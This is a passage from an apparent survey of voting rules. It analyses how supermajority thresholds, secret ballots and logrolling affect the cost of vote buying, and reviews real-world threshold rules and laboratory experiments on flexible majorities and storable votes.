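Honest members can make a supermajority rule work like unanimity. If 20 of the 100 members never take bribes and a bill needs 80 votes, the developer needs all of the other 80. Each of them is decisive, so the developer must pay 80 in total. If the bill needs only 67 votes, the developer can do without 13 of them and pays almost nothing.

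Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity by secret vote after they hear a vote buyer's offers. The buyer can then no longer capture the vote almost for free, but if the switch needs everyone's consent, the buyer only has to compensate one member to prevent it. If any single member can demand unanimity, the buyer has to compensate everybody, but each member can also veto good bills.

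### When nobody knows how much the others would lose

A buyer can profit from voters' uncertainty about whether their votes will be decisive, even without special promises to decisive voters. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a committee in which each member knows only their own loss if the proposal passes, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer publicly offers a flat payment for a yes vote. A member accepts if the payment exceeds their loss times the chance that their vote is decisive.

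Suppose two of three votes are enough. If the buyer pays only two members, both votes are decisive, and the buyer may have to pay each member up to 1, or 2 in total. Paying all three is cheaper. If members vote yes whenever their loss is below some level v, the chance that a given vote is decisive is 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v then has an expected loss of 2v²(1 − v) from voting yes, which is never more than 8/27, or about 0.3. Paying each member slightly more than that wins all three votes for a total of about 0.89.

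When losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is m votes out of n, with m below n, the cheapest total is

m × C(n, m) × (m/n)^m × (1 − m/n)^(n − m).

The table applies this formula to the assembly of 100 and compares it with the other two methods. Each cell gives the price of passing the bad bill, then the price of blocking the good one.

| Yes votes required | Flat payments, everyone's stake is 1 | Flat payments, private stakes from 0 to 1 | Extra pay for decisive votes, everyone's stake is 1 |
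|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 / 50 | 4.1 / 4.0 | Almost 0 / almost 0 |
| 67 | 67 / 34 | 5.7 / 2.9 | Almost 0 / almost 0 |
| 100 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0.4 | 100 / almost 0 |

With private stakes, moving from a simple majority to two thirds raises the price of the bad bill by only 1.6. A threshold of 99 votes would raise it only to about 37, while unanimity would raise it to 100.

Voting in a known order, as in the US Senate, makes large bodies even cheaper to buy. Early voters take the money and rely on later ones to defeat the bill. In the model, the price falls to n / (n − m + 1), where n is the number of members and m the number of votes needed to pass the bill. In a body of 100, this is 2 for a simple majority and about 2.9 for a two-thirds majority.

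Cheap capture might explain why some interest groups spend so little on politics relative to what they gain. Dal Bó cites US data in which certain groups received benefits worth roughly 10,000 times their political spending. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) instead argue that campaign contributions are a form of political participation and do not buy policy. Small contributions are consistent with both explanations, so their size alone cannot show which is right.

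### Two rival buyers

Competition between buyers raises the price. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, consider a buyer who wants a bill to pass and a rival who can make counteroffers afterwards. They find that the first buyer usually saves money by bribing more members than the bill needs to pass.

Suppose seven members have no opinion of their own and sell their votes to the higher bidder. One buyer wants to pass a bill that needs four votes, and a rival who bids second would pay up to 60 to stop it. To pass the bill, the first buyer must offer members enough that luving away the votes needed to block it would cost the rival at least 60.

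| Members bribed | Members the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 240 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 150 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 120 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 105 |

The payments are equal because the rival would bribe the cheapest members first. Bribing all seven members costs less than half as much as bribing four.

A higher threshold makes it easier for the rival to block the bill, so the first buyer has to spend more: 140 if the bill needs five votes, 210 if it needs six and 420 if it needs unanimity. In an assembly of 100, the first buyer must spend twice the rival's budget under simple majority rule, about three times under a two-thirds rule and 100 times under unanimity.

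The cheapest coalition is smaller if members dislike the bill, because the buyer must also compensate each additional member for that dislike. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, calculate that if each of the seven members needs an extra 19.5 and the rival would pay only 12, the cheapest coalition has four members and costs 128. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for when a minimal coalition forms.

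Critics object that nothing stops the rival from making offers at the same time. Fehrler and Schneider tested both sequential and simultaneous offers with 162 students who played the buyers. The students bought larger majorities than they needed, as the theory predicts, but these were often not the predicted size. In the case where winning was most expensive but still profitable, about a third of first buyers offered nothing. The theory predicted behaviour less well when both sides made offers at once.

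A large majority is weak evidence that a bill is good when votes can be bought. Under Dal Bó's method of bribery, for example, a captured committee may pass a bill narrowly or unanimously. This is a problem for flexible thresholds, which rely on broad support as a sign that a drastic proposal benefits the group.

### Trading votes instead of money

Members can also pay each other in votes. Logrolling, as political scientists call it, needs neither money nor an outsider, so a ban on selling votes for money does not prevent it. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, give an example with three voters and three projects:

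| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| Voter 2 | −4 | −2 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | −6 | 2 | 3 |

If everyone votes honestly, simple majority rule passes only C, for a total of 3, while unanimity passes nothing. But under simple majority rule, voters 1 and 3 can agree to support both A and B. Each of them gains 1 from the deal, but voter 2 loses 6, and the total falls to −1. Under unanimity, the only deal all three will accept is to pass B and C, which gives a total of 5.

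Charroin and Vanberg simulated 10,000 random sets of projects for each of several group sizes and numbers of projects. Members took turns proposing the deal that was best for themselves. In the table, a value of 1 is the average result under unanimity when everyone votes honestly.

| Voters | Situation | Simple majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Honest voting | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Deals across 3 projects | 1.84 | 1.24 |
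| 3 | Deals across 18 projects | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| 5 | Honest voting | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | Deals across 9 projects | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| 5 | Deals across 18 projects | 2.98 | 4.84 |

Under simple majority rule, a deal can harm people who are not part of it, which unanimity prevents because each of them could block it. In the simulations, unanimity was ahead with 9 or more projects when there were three voters, and with 12 or more when there were five.

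Real people make fewer deals than the simulated voters. Charroin and Vanberg had 144 participants vote in groups of three, with a chat box for bargaining. Under simple majority rule, participants made about 45% of the predicted deals that benefited the group as a whole, but only 22% of those that harmed it. Under unanimity, they made 67% of the predicted deals involving two projects and 23% of those involving three. The advantage of unanimity probably doesn't extend to an assembly of 100, where a deal might need everyone's consent.

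### Secret ballots and larger groups

If ballots are secret, a buyer can no longer reward decisive voters and has to pay according to the result. Dal Bó shows that passing a bill then again requires fully compensating a bare majority, which is 51 in the assembly.

Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, find that secrecy works well against competing interest groups but much less well against a single buyer. This is compatible with Dal Bó's result, because in his model a single buyer who pays a flat price for each vote pays the same whether or not ballots are secret. With one buyer, secrecy helps by ruling out more elaborate promises.

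Publishing vote totals lets buyers base bribes on vote shares. Morgan and Várdy find that voting bodies are especially at risk when buyers can base payments on both individual votes and vote shares. Dal Bó considers schemes based on vote shares alone impractical in a general election, because the buyer would probably have to advertise the bribes.

Secret voting is harder to justify for legislators, because voters need to know how their representatives voted. Dal Bó finds that bribing a committee of three costs as much under open voting as under secret voting if a bad vote damages a member's career at least twice as much as the bill itself would. Open voting is then the better choice, since voters can remove the members who took bribes. The economist Heckelman notes that the secret ballot ended direct vote buying but also gave incumbents an advantage.

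Minority Voting and the rule that taxes only the winning majority both reveal how people voted, so a buyer can check whether the people they bribed voted as agreed.

Enlarging the group gives only limited protection against vote buying. If the buyer has to compensate a majority in full, a group 100 times as large costs 100 times as much. With private losses and flat payments, the cost rises more slowly because each vote is less likely to be decisive in a larger group. A simple majority in a group of 10,000 then costs about 40, ten times as much as in a group of 100. If the buyer offers extra pay for decisive votes, buying a majority costs almost nothing at any group size. Morgan and Várdy find that when buyers compete, a larger body may even be easier to buy than a smaller one.

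Vote buying is easy in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote online with tradable tokens, usually one vote per token. According to *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), software can automatically buy votes and check that sellers voted as agreed, and marketplaces such as Votium already do this. A buyer has to win over many small holders if tokens are widely spread, but only a few large ones if tokens are concentrated. *B-Privacy* (2025) proposes measuring the privacy of such votes by the cost of bribing voters, because buyers can pay less when they can tell more precisely how people voted.

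### Small groups, vetoes and bought proposers

A buyer needs fewer votes when a random group votes first than in a compulsory vote of all citizens. In the earlier example of 5 million citizens, the first group of 53,000 normally gives option A a lead of about 2,100, and either side needs a lead of about 1,600 to keep everyone else at home. To win for B, a buyer has to persuade about 1,850 members to switch, compared with about 100,000 people in the compulsory vote. In the same model, so few people turn out for an ordinary voluntary vote that about 50 switched votes would almost certainly be enough. Drawing the group at the last moment and keeping its members' names secret would make bribery harder.

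Giving the losers a veto over taxes has the same effect on bribery as unanimity. If a project would harm everyone, each citizen can vote no in the first round and refuse the financing plan in the second, so a buyer has to compensate them all. Blocking a good project takes a much smaller bribe. In the example of the five citizens, either D or E writes the plan and leaves the other with a gain of exactly 0. A secret bribe of one cent is then enough to make that person refuse, and the group forgoes a gain of more than 10. A plan writer who learned of the bribe could outbid it, but only up to a little over 2. Under simple majority rule, a buyer would have to pay C about 1 to stop A's proposal.

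No threshold prevents a buyer from bribing the only proposer to do nothing. If a good bill would give the proposer 1, keeping it off the agenda costs about 1, whether the bill needs 51 votes or 100.

A buyer who bribes only the proposer can still get a bad bill passed, because the proposer can win votes with subsidies funded by taxes on other members. In the 100-member assembly, with λ at 0.2, the proposer could add a subsidy of 1 for each of 51 members and tax the other 49 about 1.25 each. Under a two-thirds rule, 67 members would get the subsidy and the other 33 would be taxed about 2.44 each. Unanimity or a ban on subsidies prevents this, while a tax cap limits it.

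A proposer may also influence how others vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that the option a proposer votes for does better than the proposer's own votes explain. This advantage is more than twice as large when that option comes first on the ballot. Poorly informed voters may be following the proposer's lead, which would make the proposer worth bribing. But proposers may also prefer options that are already popular, and the data do not show that anyone took a bribe.

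## Evidence from votes already held and from laboratories

Most of the results so far come from models. But some governments already use thresholds that depend on the proposal, and economists have tested a few related rules in laboratories.

### School budgets in New York

New York's school districts put their budgets to a public vote every May. Since 2012, a budget that raises the property tax by more than a set limit has needed 60% of the vote, while any other budget needs a simple majority. The basic limit is 2% or the rate of inflation, whichever is lower. The New York State Senate's *Limitations upon school district tax levies* lists exceptions, such as large court judgments and some increases in pension costs, so each district has its own limit. A bill published by the New York State Senate would replace "sixty percent" in the law with "a majority", so every budget would need only a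 simple majority.

The table shows how school district budgets did in the May votes. The figures come from Education Week (2012) and the state's association of school boards, NYSSBA, in *Overall, voters approve 97% of school district budgets* (2025) and *Voters approve 96% of school district budgets* (2026). The 2026 figures are preliminary.

| Year | Budgets within the limit that passed | Budgets above the limit that passed |
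|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 618 of 623 (99%) | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| 2025 | 626 of 632 (99%) | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| 2026 | 608 of 623 (98%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |

Budgets above the limit face a higher threshold and also ask for more money, and both contribute to the gap between the columns. Several of these budgets won a majority and failed only because of the higher threshold. *School budget votes bring defeats, razor-thin margins and board shakeups* (2026) reports that Odessa-Montour's budget failed with 56.8% support and Prattsburgh's with 303 votes to 213, or 58.7%. On Long Island, Shelter Island's and Elwood's budgets failed with 54.8% and 54.2%, according to Newsday (2025). WAMC's *Most school budgets in New York State are approved in Tuesday's voting* (2024) reports that Northville's budget came even closer in 2024, with 59.7%.

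A 60% threshold maximizes total welfare if each opponent loses 1.5 times as much as each supporter gains. Defeating Prattsburgh's proposal was better for its voters in total only if the average opponent stood to lose at least 1.42 times what the average supporter stood to gain. That is plausible, since the district wanted to raise its property tax by 40.6%. Northville wanted a rise of only 6.5%, and defeating its proposal was better in total only if the ratio was at least 1.48. New York's rule has only one step, so both proposals faced the same threshold. A threshold that kept rising with the size of the tax increase would have required a larger majority in Prattsburgh than in Northville.

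The rule probably has its largest effect before anyone votes. A district that expects 55% support has a strong reason to trim its budget to the limit, and only about 5 to 7% of districts propose more in a typical year. AuSable Valley made its cut publicly, after voters rejected its first 2026 budget, which was above the limit. The revised budget was below the limit and passed, according to NYSUT (2026), the state's teachers' union. Voters across the state rejected 28 budgets in May, but only five districts still had no approved budget after the second round of votes.

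We cannot tell from these counts how many districts trimmed their plans in advance, or by how much. To find out, researchers would have to compare each district's proposed tax with its own limit. If many proposals were just below the limit and few just above it, the rule would be the likely reason. The average tax rise of 2.94% in 2026 is little evidence by itself, because the exceptions allow many districts to exceed 2% without needing 60% of the vote.

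NYSUT's account also illustrates how much turnout matters. Ogdensburg's budget was within the limit but failed in May. The local union then phoned voters and went door to door, turnout doubled, and the district passed a budget in June. In Prattsburgh, where 516 people voted, the budget would have reached 60% if 11 fewer opponents had voted.

Because the limit applies to the rise over the previous year's tax, a bare majority can raise the tax by 2% each year, or 22% over ten years. The same rise in a single year would need 60% of the vote.

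### California's school bonds and the EU Council

Since voters changed the rule in 2000, a school bond in California has needed 55% of the vote if it meets certain conditions and two thirds if it does not. To qualify for the 55% threshold, the district must list the projects, pay for yearly audits, appoint a citizens' oversight committee and keep the expected tax below a ceiling. For a district that runs both elementary and high schools, the ceiling is 60 dollars a year per 100,000 dollars of assessed property value.

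Under this design, a district can lower its threshold by accepting supervision, not just by keeping its proposal modest. Supervision makes it harder to spend the money on something else. A court or an auditor can check each condition without estimating anyone's gains or losses.

A district can get around the tax ceiling by splitting its request, as with any rule that counts steps separately. The ceiling applies to the bonds approved at a single election, so a district that wants a tax of 90 dollars can ask for 60 now and 30 a few years later, needing 55% each time instead of two thirds once. A separate limit on total debt prevents it from doing this indefinitely.

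In the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments vote, the threshold depends on who wrote the proposal. Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the higher threshold. Under both thresholds, the states in favour must also contain at least 65% of the EU's population.

| Origin of the proposal | Share of member states needed | Number of the 27 states | Number of states that can always block it |
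|---|---|---|---|
| The European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief | 55% | 15 | 13 |
| Anyone else | 72% | 20 | 8 |

The higher threshold seldom applies, because the Commission writes nearly all draft EU laws. The rule strengthens the Commission as agenda setter. It is not a flexible majority rule in Gersbach's sense, because the threshold does not depend on how drastic a proposal is. Another treaty article strengthens the Commission further by requiring unanimity for the Council to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes. Fifteen states can therefore accept a text that 26 would prefer to change. The model of a single proposer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer fits quite well here, except that the Commission can revise its text while the governments are still negotiating.

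### Double majorities in Switzerland and Los Angeles

A change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of all voters and a majority of the cantons, the states that make up the country. Between 1848 and 2020, the cantons stopped ten changes that most voters had supported. The last was a 2020 proposal to make Swiss companies liable for harm they do abroad, which 50.7% of voters approved but most cantons rejected.

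This double majority protects people in small cantons, whatever the subject of the vote. Zurich has about forty times as many inhabitants as Uri, but each has one cantonal vote. The rule does not protect a minority spread evenly across the country, such as the people who would pay a particular tax. Gersbach's double majority rule divides voters into those the proposal would tax and those it would not. Gersbach accepts that the Swiss rule does not match it.

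He considers the November 2002 vote on splitting Los Angeles a closer match, because each group of voters corresponded to one side of the proposed division. Residents of the San Fernando Valley, where about a third of the city's people lived, wanted to form their own city. The proposal needed a majority both in the Valley and in the city as a whole. It won narrowly in the Valley and lost by about two to one citywide.

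The two counts in Los Angeles overlapped, since Valley voters were also part of the citywide total, whereas in Gersbach's scheme nobody belongs to both groups. This can change the result. Suppose the Valley has a third of the voters, 90% of them want to leave, and 40% of the other voters agree. The citywide count is then 57% in favour and the split goes ahead. If the rest of the city were counted separately, the split would fail because most voters there oppose it.

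### Students choose their own thresholds

Flexible thresholds depend on someone being able to match the required majority to the stakes. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can do this when they know the stakes exactly. They ran the experiment in a Nuremberg laboratory in 2015, with 130 participants in groups of five. Each participant saw 21 projects in turn. For each project, they learned what a group member might gain or lose and how likely this was, but not yet what they themselves would get. They then chose how many of the five votes the project should need, from one to five.

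In one project, each member had a two-thirds chance of gaining 1.50 euros and a one-third chance of losing 4. The threshold formula gives 4/5.5, or 73%, so the project needs four votes out of five. Two losers can then block it, as they should, because together they would lose 8 euros while the other three would gain a total of 4.50.

At the end, the group voted on three of the projects for real money. Participants now knew their own gains and losses. The computer applied the threshold that a randomly chosen member had picked, so everyone had a reason to choose a threshold carefully.

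The table compares the best threshold with the participants' choices. The gains are expected totals in euros for a group of five if everyone votes honestly.

| Votes the best rule requires | Average number chosen | Gain under the best rule | Gain under the chosen rules | Gain under simple majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.71 | 3.61 | 3.77 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.55 | 1.90 | 2.55 |
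| 4 | 3.6 | 1.37 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.56 | −0.93 | −2.03 |
| All 21 projects | 3.1 | 3.11 | 1.97 | 1.82 |

Participants moved the threshold in the right direction, but less than half as far as they should have. Their rules secured 63% of the possible gain, while simple majority rule for every project would have secured 59%. Being able to adjust the threshold therefore closed only about an eighth of the gap between simple majority rule and the full possible gain. It helped when the best rule was extreme but did harm when the best rule was a simple majority.

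Few of the losses came from reluctance to depart from simple majority rule. Participants chose it 23% of the time, and it was the best rule 24% of the time. In 36% of their choices, they let one or two of the five voters pass a project. People who do not yet know which side they will be on seem willing to use thresholds below one half, though such thresholds may be hard to defend in public.

Choices that protected the wrong side, such as requiring four votes when two would have been best, made up 16% of the choices and caused 59% of the losses. A minority of participants made most of them. The 24 whose choices ran against the stakes or ignored them did worse on average than somebody picking thresholds at random, while the 60 who followed the stakes most closely lost less than half as much as simple majority rule would have. One person chose the best rule all 21 times. A group that adopted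 the median of its members' suggestions, instead of one member's, would probably have avoided many of the worst results.

Participants made another mistake that is likely to occur outside the laboratory too. When gains and losses were both 2.50 euros, the best threshold was always three votes, but participants chose 2.4 on average if a gain was more likely, 3.0 if both were equally likely and 3.7 if a loss was more likely. If most people lose, most will already vote no, so raising the threshold counts their losses twice.

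Participants did not always vote honestly in the final stage, although honesty was their best strategy. People who would gain from the project cast 218 votes, 20% of them against it, while people who would lose cast 172 votes, 9% of them in favour. Grüner and colleagues suggest that some voters wanted to spare others a loss. The threshold formula assumes selfish voting, so a few considerate voters change the best threshold. Poor thresholds and unexpected votes together meant that the groups achieved only 48% of what was possible, though in 53 of the 78 votes the result was as good as under the best rule.

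Participants in this experiment chose the rule without knowing their own interests, as Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires. Hoffmann and Renes had participants choose between decision rules before and after learning their own payoffs, and the choices generally differed. In an earlier experiment by Engelmann and Grüner, some people who already knew their interests still picked rules that were good for the group but not for themselves. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (2025), Hoffer and Niederjohn let whole groups choose their own voting rule and report behaviour consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's model.

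### Why vetoes raised payments but not profits

Nicklisch and Fischer ran an experiment that bears on the veto Minority Voting gives the losers. In Jena, 300 students in groups of five could pay into a public good and then voted on whether to provide it. Each member had 20 points, and every point paid in was worth 0.4 points to each of the five. If the vote failed, anyone who had paid in got the payment back minus 1 point. Each group played ten rounds, and the students then played ten more in new groups.

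A hundred students played under unanimity and a hundred under simple majority rule. For the remaining hundred, the project always went ahead and the vote was only an expression of opinion.

The higher payments under unanimity lasted. About as many students paid in more than 15 points at the end as at the start. Payments under simple majority rule were no higher than under automatic approval. Students voted yes about equally often under unanimity and simple majority rule, but unanimity led to far more rejections. For example, if each of five members independently votes yes 80% of the time, the project passes 94% of the time under simple majority rule and only 33% of the time under unanimity.

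Projects that passed under unanimity earned more than those that passed under the other rules. When rejected projects are included, earnings were lowest under unanimity, though the difference was clear only in the later rounds of each half. Banks, Plott and Porter found the same pattern in 1988, with higher payments but lower overall efficiency under unanimity.

The students' vetoes could greatly reduce the group's total points. Suppose one member contributes 20 points and the other four contribute 5 each. If the project goes ahead, the large contributor ends up with 16 points and the others with 31 each. If it fails, everybody has 19. The large contributor gains 3 points by vetoing the project, and the group as a whole loses 45.

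Also, under unanimity, the more a member had paid relative to the others, the more likely they were to vote no, even after allowing for whether the project would leave them better off. This is a bad sign for Minority Voting, where the person who writes the financing plan can take all the remaining gain and leave the other losers exactly as well off as before. They accept this in Gersbach's model, but real people might refuse out of resentment, and the plan writer would then have to share the gain.

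### Storable votes in committees and student elections

Storable votes have more experimental support than any other rule that lets people put weight on what matters to them. *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman 2008) summarizes the early committee experiments. Participants cast more votes when they had more at stake, and their total gains were usually higher than under simple majority rule. In the 2006 experiments by Casella, Gelman and Thomas Palfrey, participants did not spend their votes exactly as the theory predicted, but their gains came very close to the predicted level, so the rule seems to work even if people do not solve the model.

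A later experiment by Casella, Palfrey and Raymond Riezman put some participants in a permanent minority, the situation simple majority rule handles worst. The minority won some decisions by saving its votes for them. Its wins usually came when it cared a great deal and the majority did not, so the group as a whole lost little or even gained.

In the 2006 student elections at Columbia University, Casella and three colleagues asked voters how important each contest was to them and where they would have used one extra vote. They used the answers to simulate many elections with and without the extra vote. When the minority cared more than the majority, it won at least one contest 15 to 30% of the time, and total welfare rose in 85 to 95% of those cases. But the extra vote was hypothetical, so nobody had a reason to campaign for it or to coordinate its use.

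Cumulative voting applies a similar idea to elections for several seats, letting voters give more than one vote to the same candidate. US courts have recommended it to remedy unfair representation in local elections, and Casella and Gelman cite some evidence from actual elections that it helps minorities. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021) tested it in a laboratory where voting had a cost. As the theory predicts, the minority's turnout rose relative to the majority's, and the minority won a larger share of the seats. This evidence is useful because the other storable-vote experiments don't let voters stay at home.

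These gains shrink quickly as the group grows. By Casella and Gelman's formula, 1,000 people who vote on two questions under simple majority rule each get their way 51.3% of the time. With a bonus vote equal to an ordinary one, they get their way 51.6% of the time on the question where they use it and 50.8% on the other. The benefit stays large in big electorates only if one side of a question cares more than the other. That may be common. A study of more than 800 California ballot measures from 1912 to 1989 found that the public is typically split about evenly on them, and in an even split any difference in stakes should decide the outcome.

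### The rules nobody appears to have tried

No published experiment or actual vote appears to have tested Minority Voting, Balanced Voting, Assessment Voting or Pendular Voting. In a paper dated September 2026, Biard and colleagues still treat Minority Voting purely as theory, and the extensions they propose, such as letting voters abstain or adding a third round, are also theoretical models.

Some indirect evidence supports the assumptions behind these rules. Assessment Voting relies on the prediction that people stay at home when their vote is unlikely to matter. David Levine and Thomas Palfrey tested this in 2007 with laboratory electorates of 3 to 51 people who had to pay to vote. As the theory predicts, turnout fell as the electorate grew, and supporters of the smaller side were more likely to vote. But turnout in the larger electorates was higher than predicted. If it were also higher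 than predicted after a random group had voted, some of the trailing side's supporters would vote, and the leading side would need a larger lead in that group than the formula suggests.

Experiments with small groups of students are a good way to test whether people understand a rule and respond to its incentives, and they can expose mistakes in the theory, as the refusals in Jena did. They are much less informative about large electorates. In an evenly divided group of five, a vote is decisive 38% of the time. Among 100,000 evenly divided voters, it is decisive about 0.25% of the time, and those voters also have parties and news media to guide them. Experimenters tell participants exactly how much money each result is worth to them, whereas real voters have to work out how an airport or a tax would affect them and can argue about it. Losing 5 euros twice in an hour is also a poor model of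 what happens to a community that loses every vote for thirty years.

Biard and colleagues predict that Minority Voting lowers a first-round loser's chance of losing again from 46.0% to 44.4% in a committee of 101. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 15,000 observations of losers under each rule. In a committee of five, they predict a drop from 31% to 25%, and detecting it would still take more than 800 observations under each rule.

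Other predictions could be tested with small experiments. In the earlier example of Minority Voting with four supporters among five citizens, the project always passes if the supporters can coordinate, but only 28% of the time if they cannot. A few dozen groups of students would be enough to show which prediction is closer to the truth.
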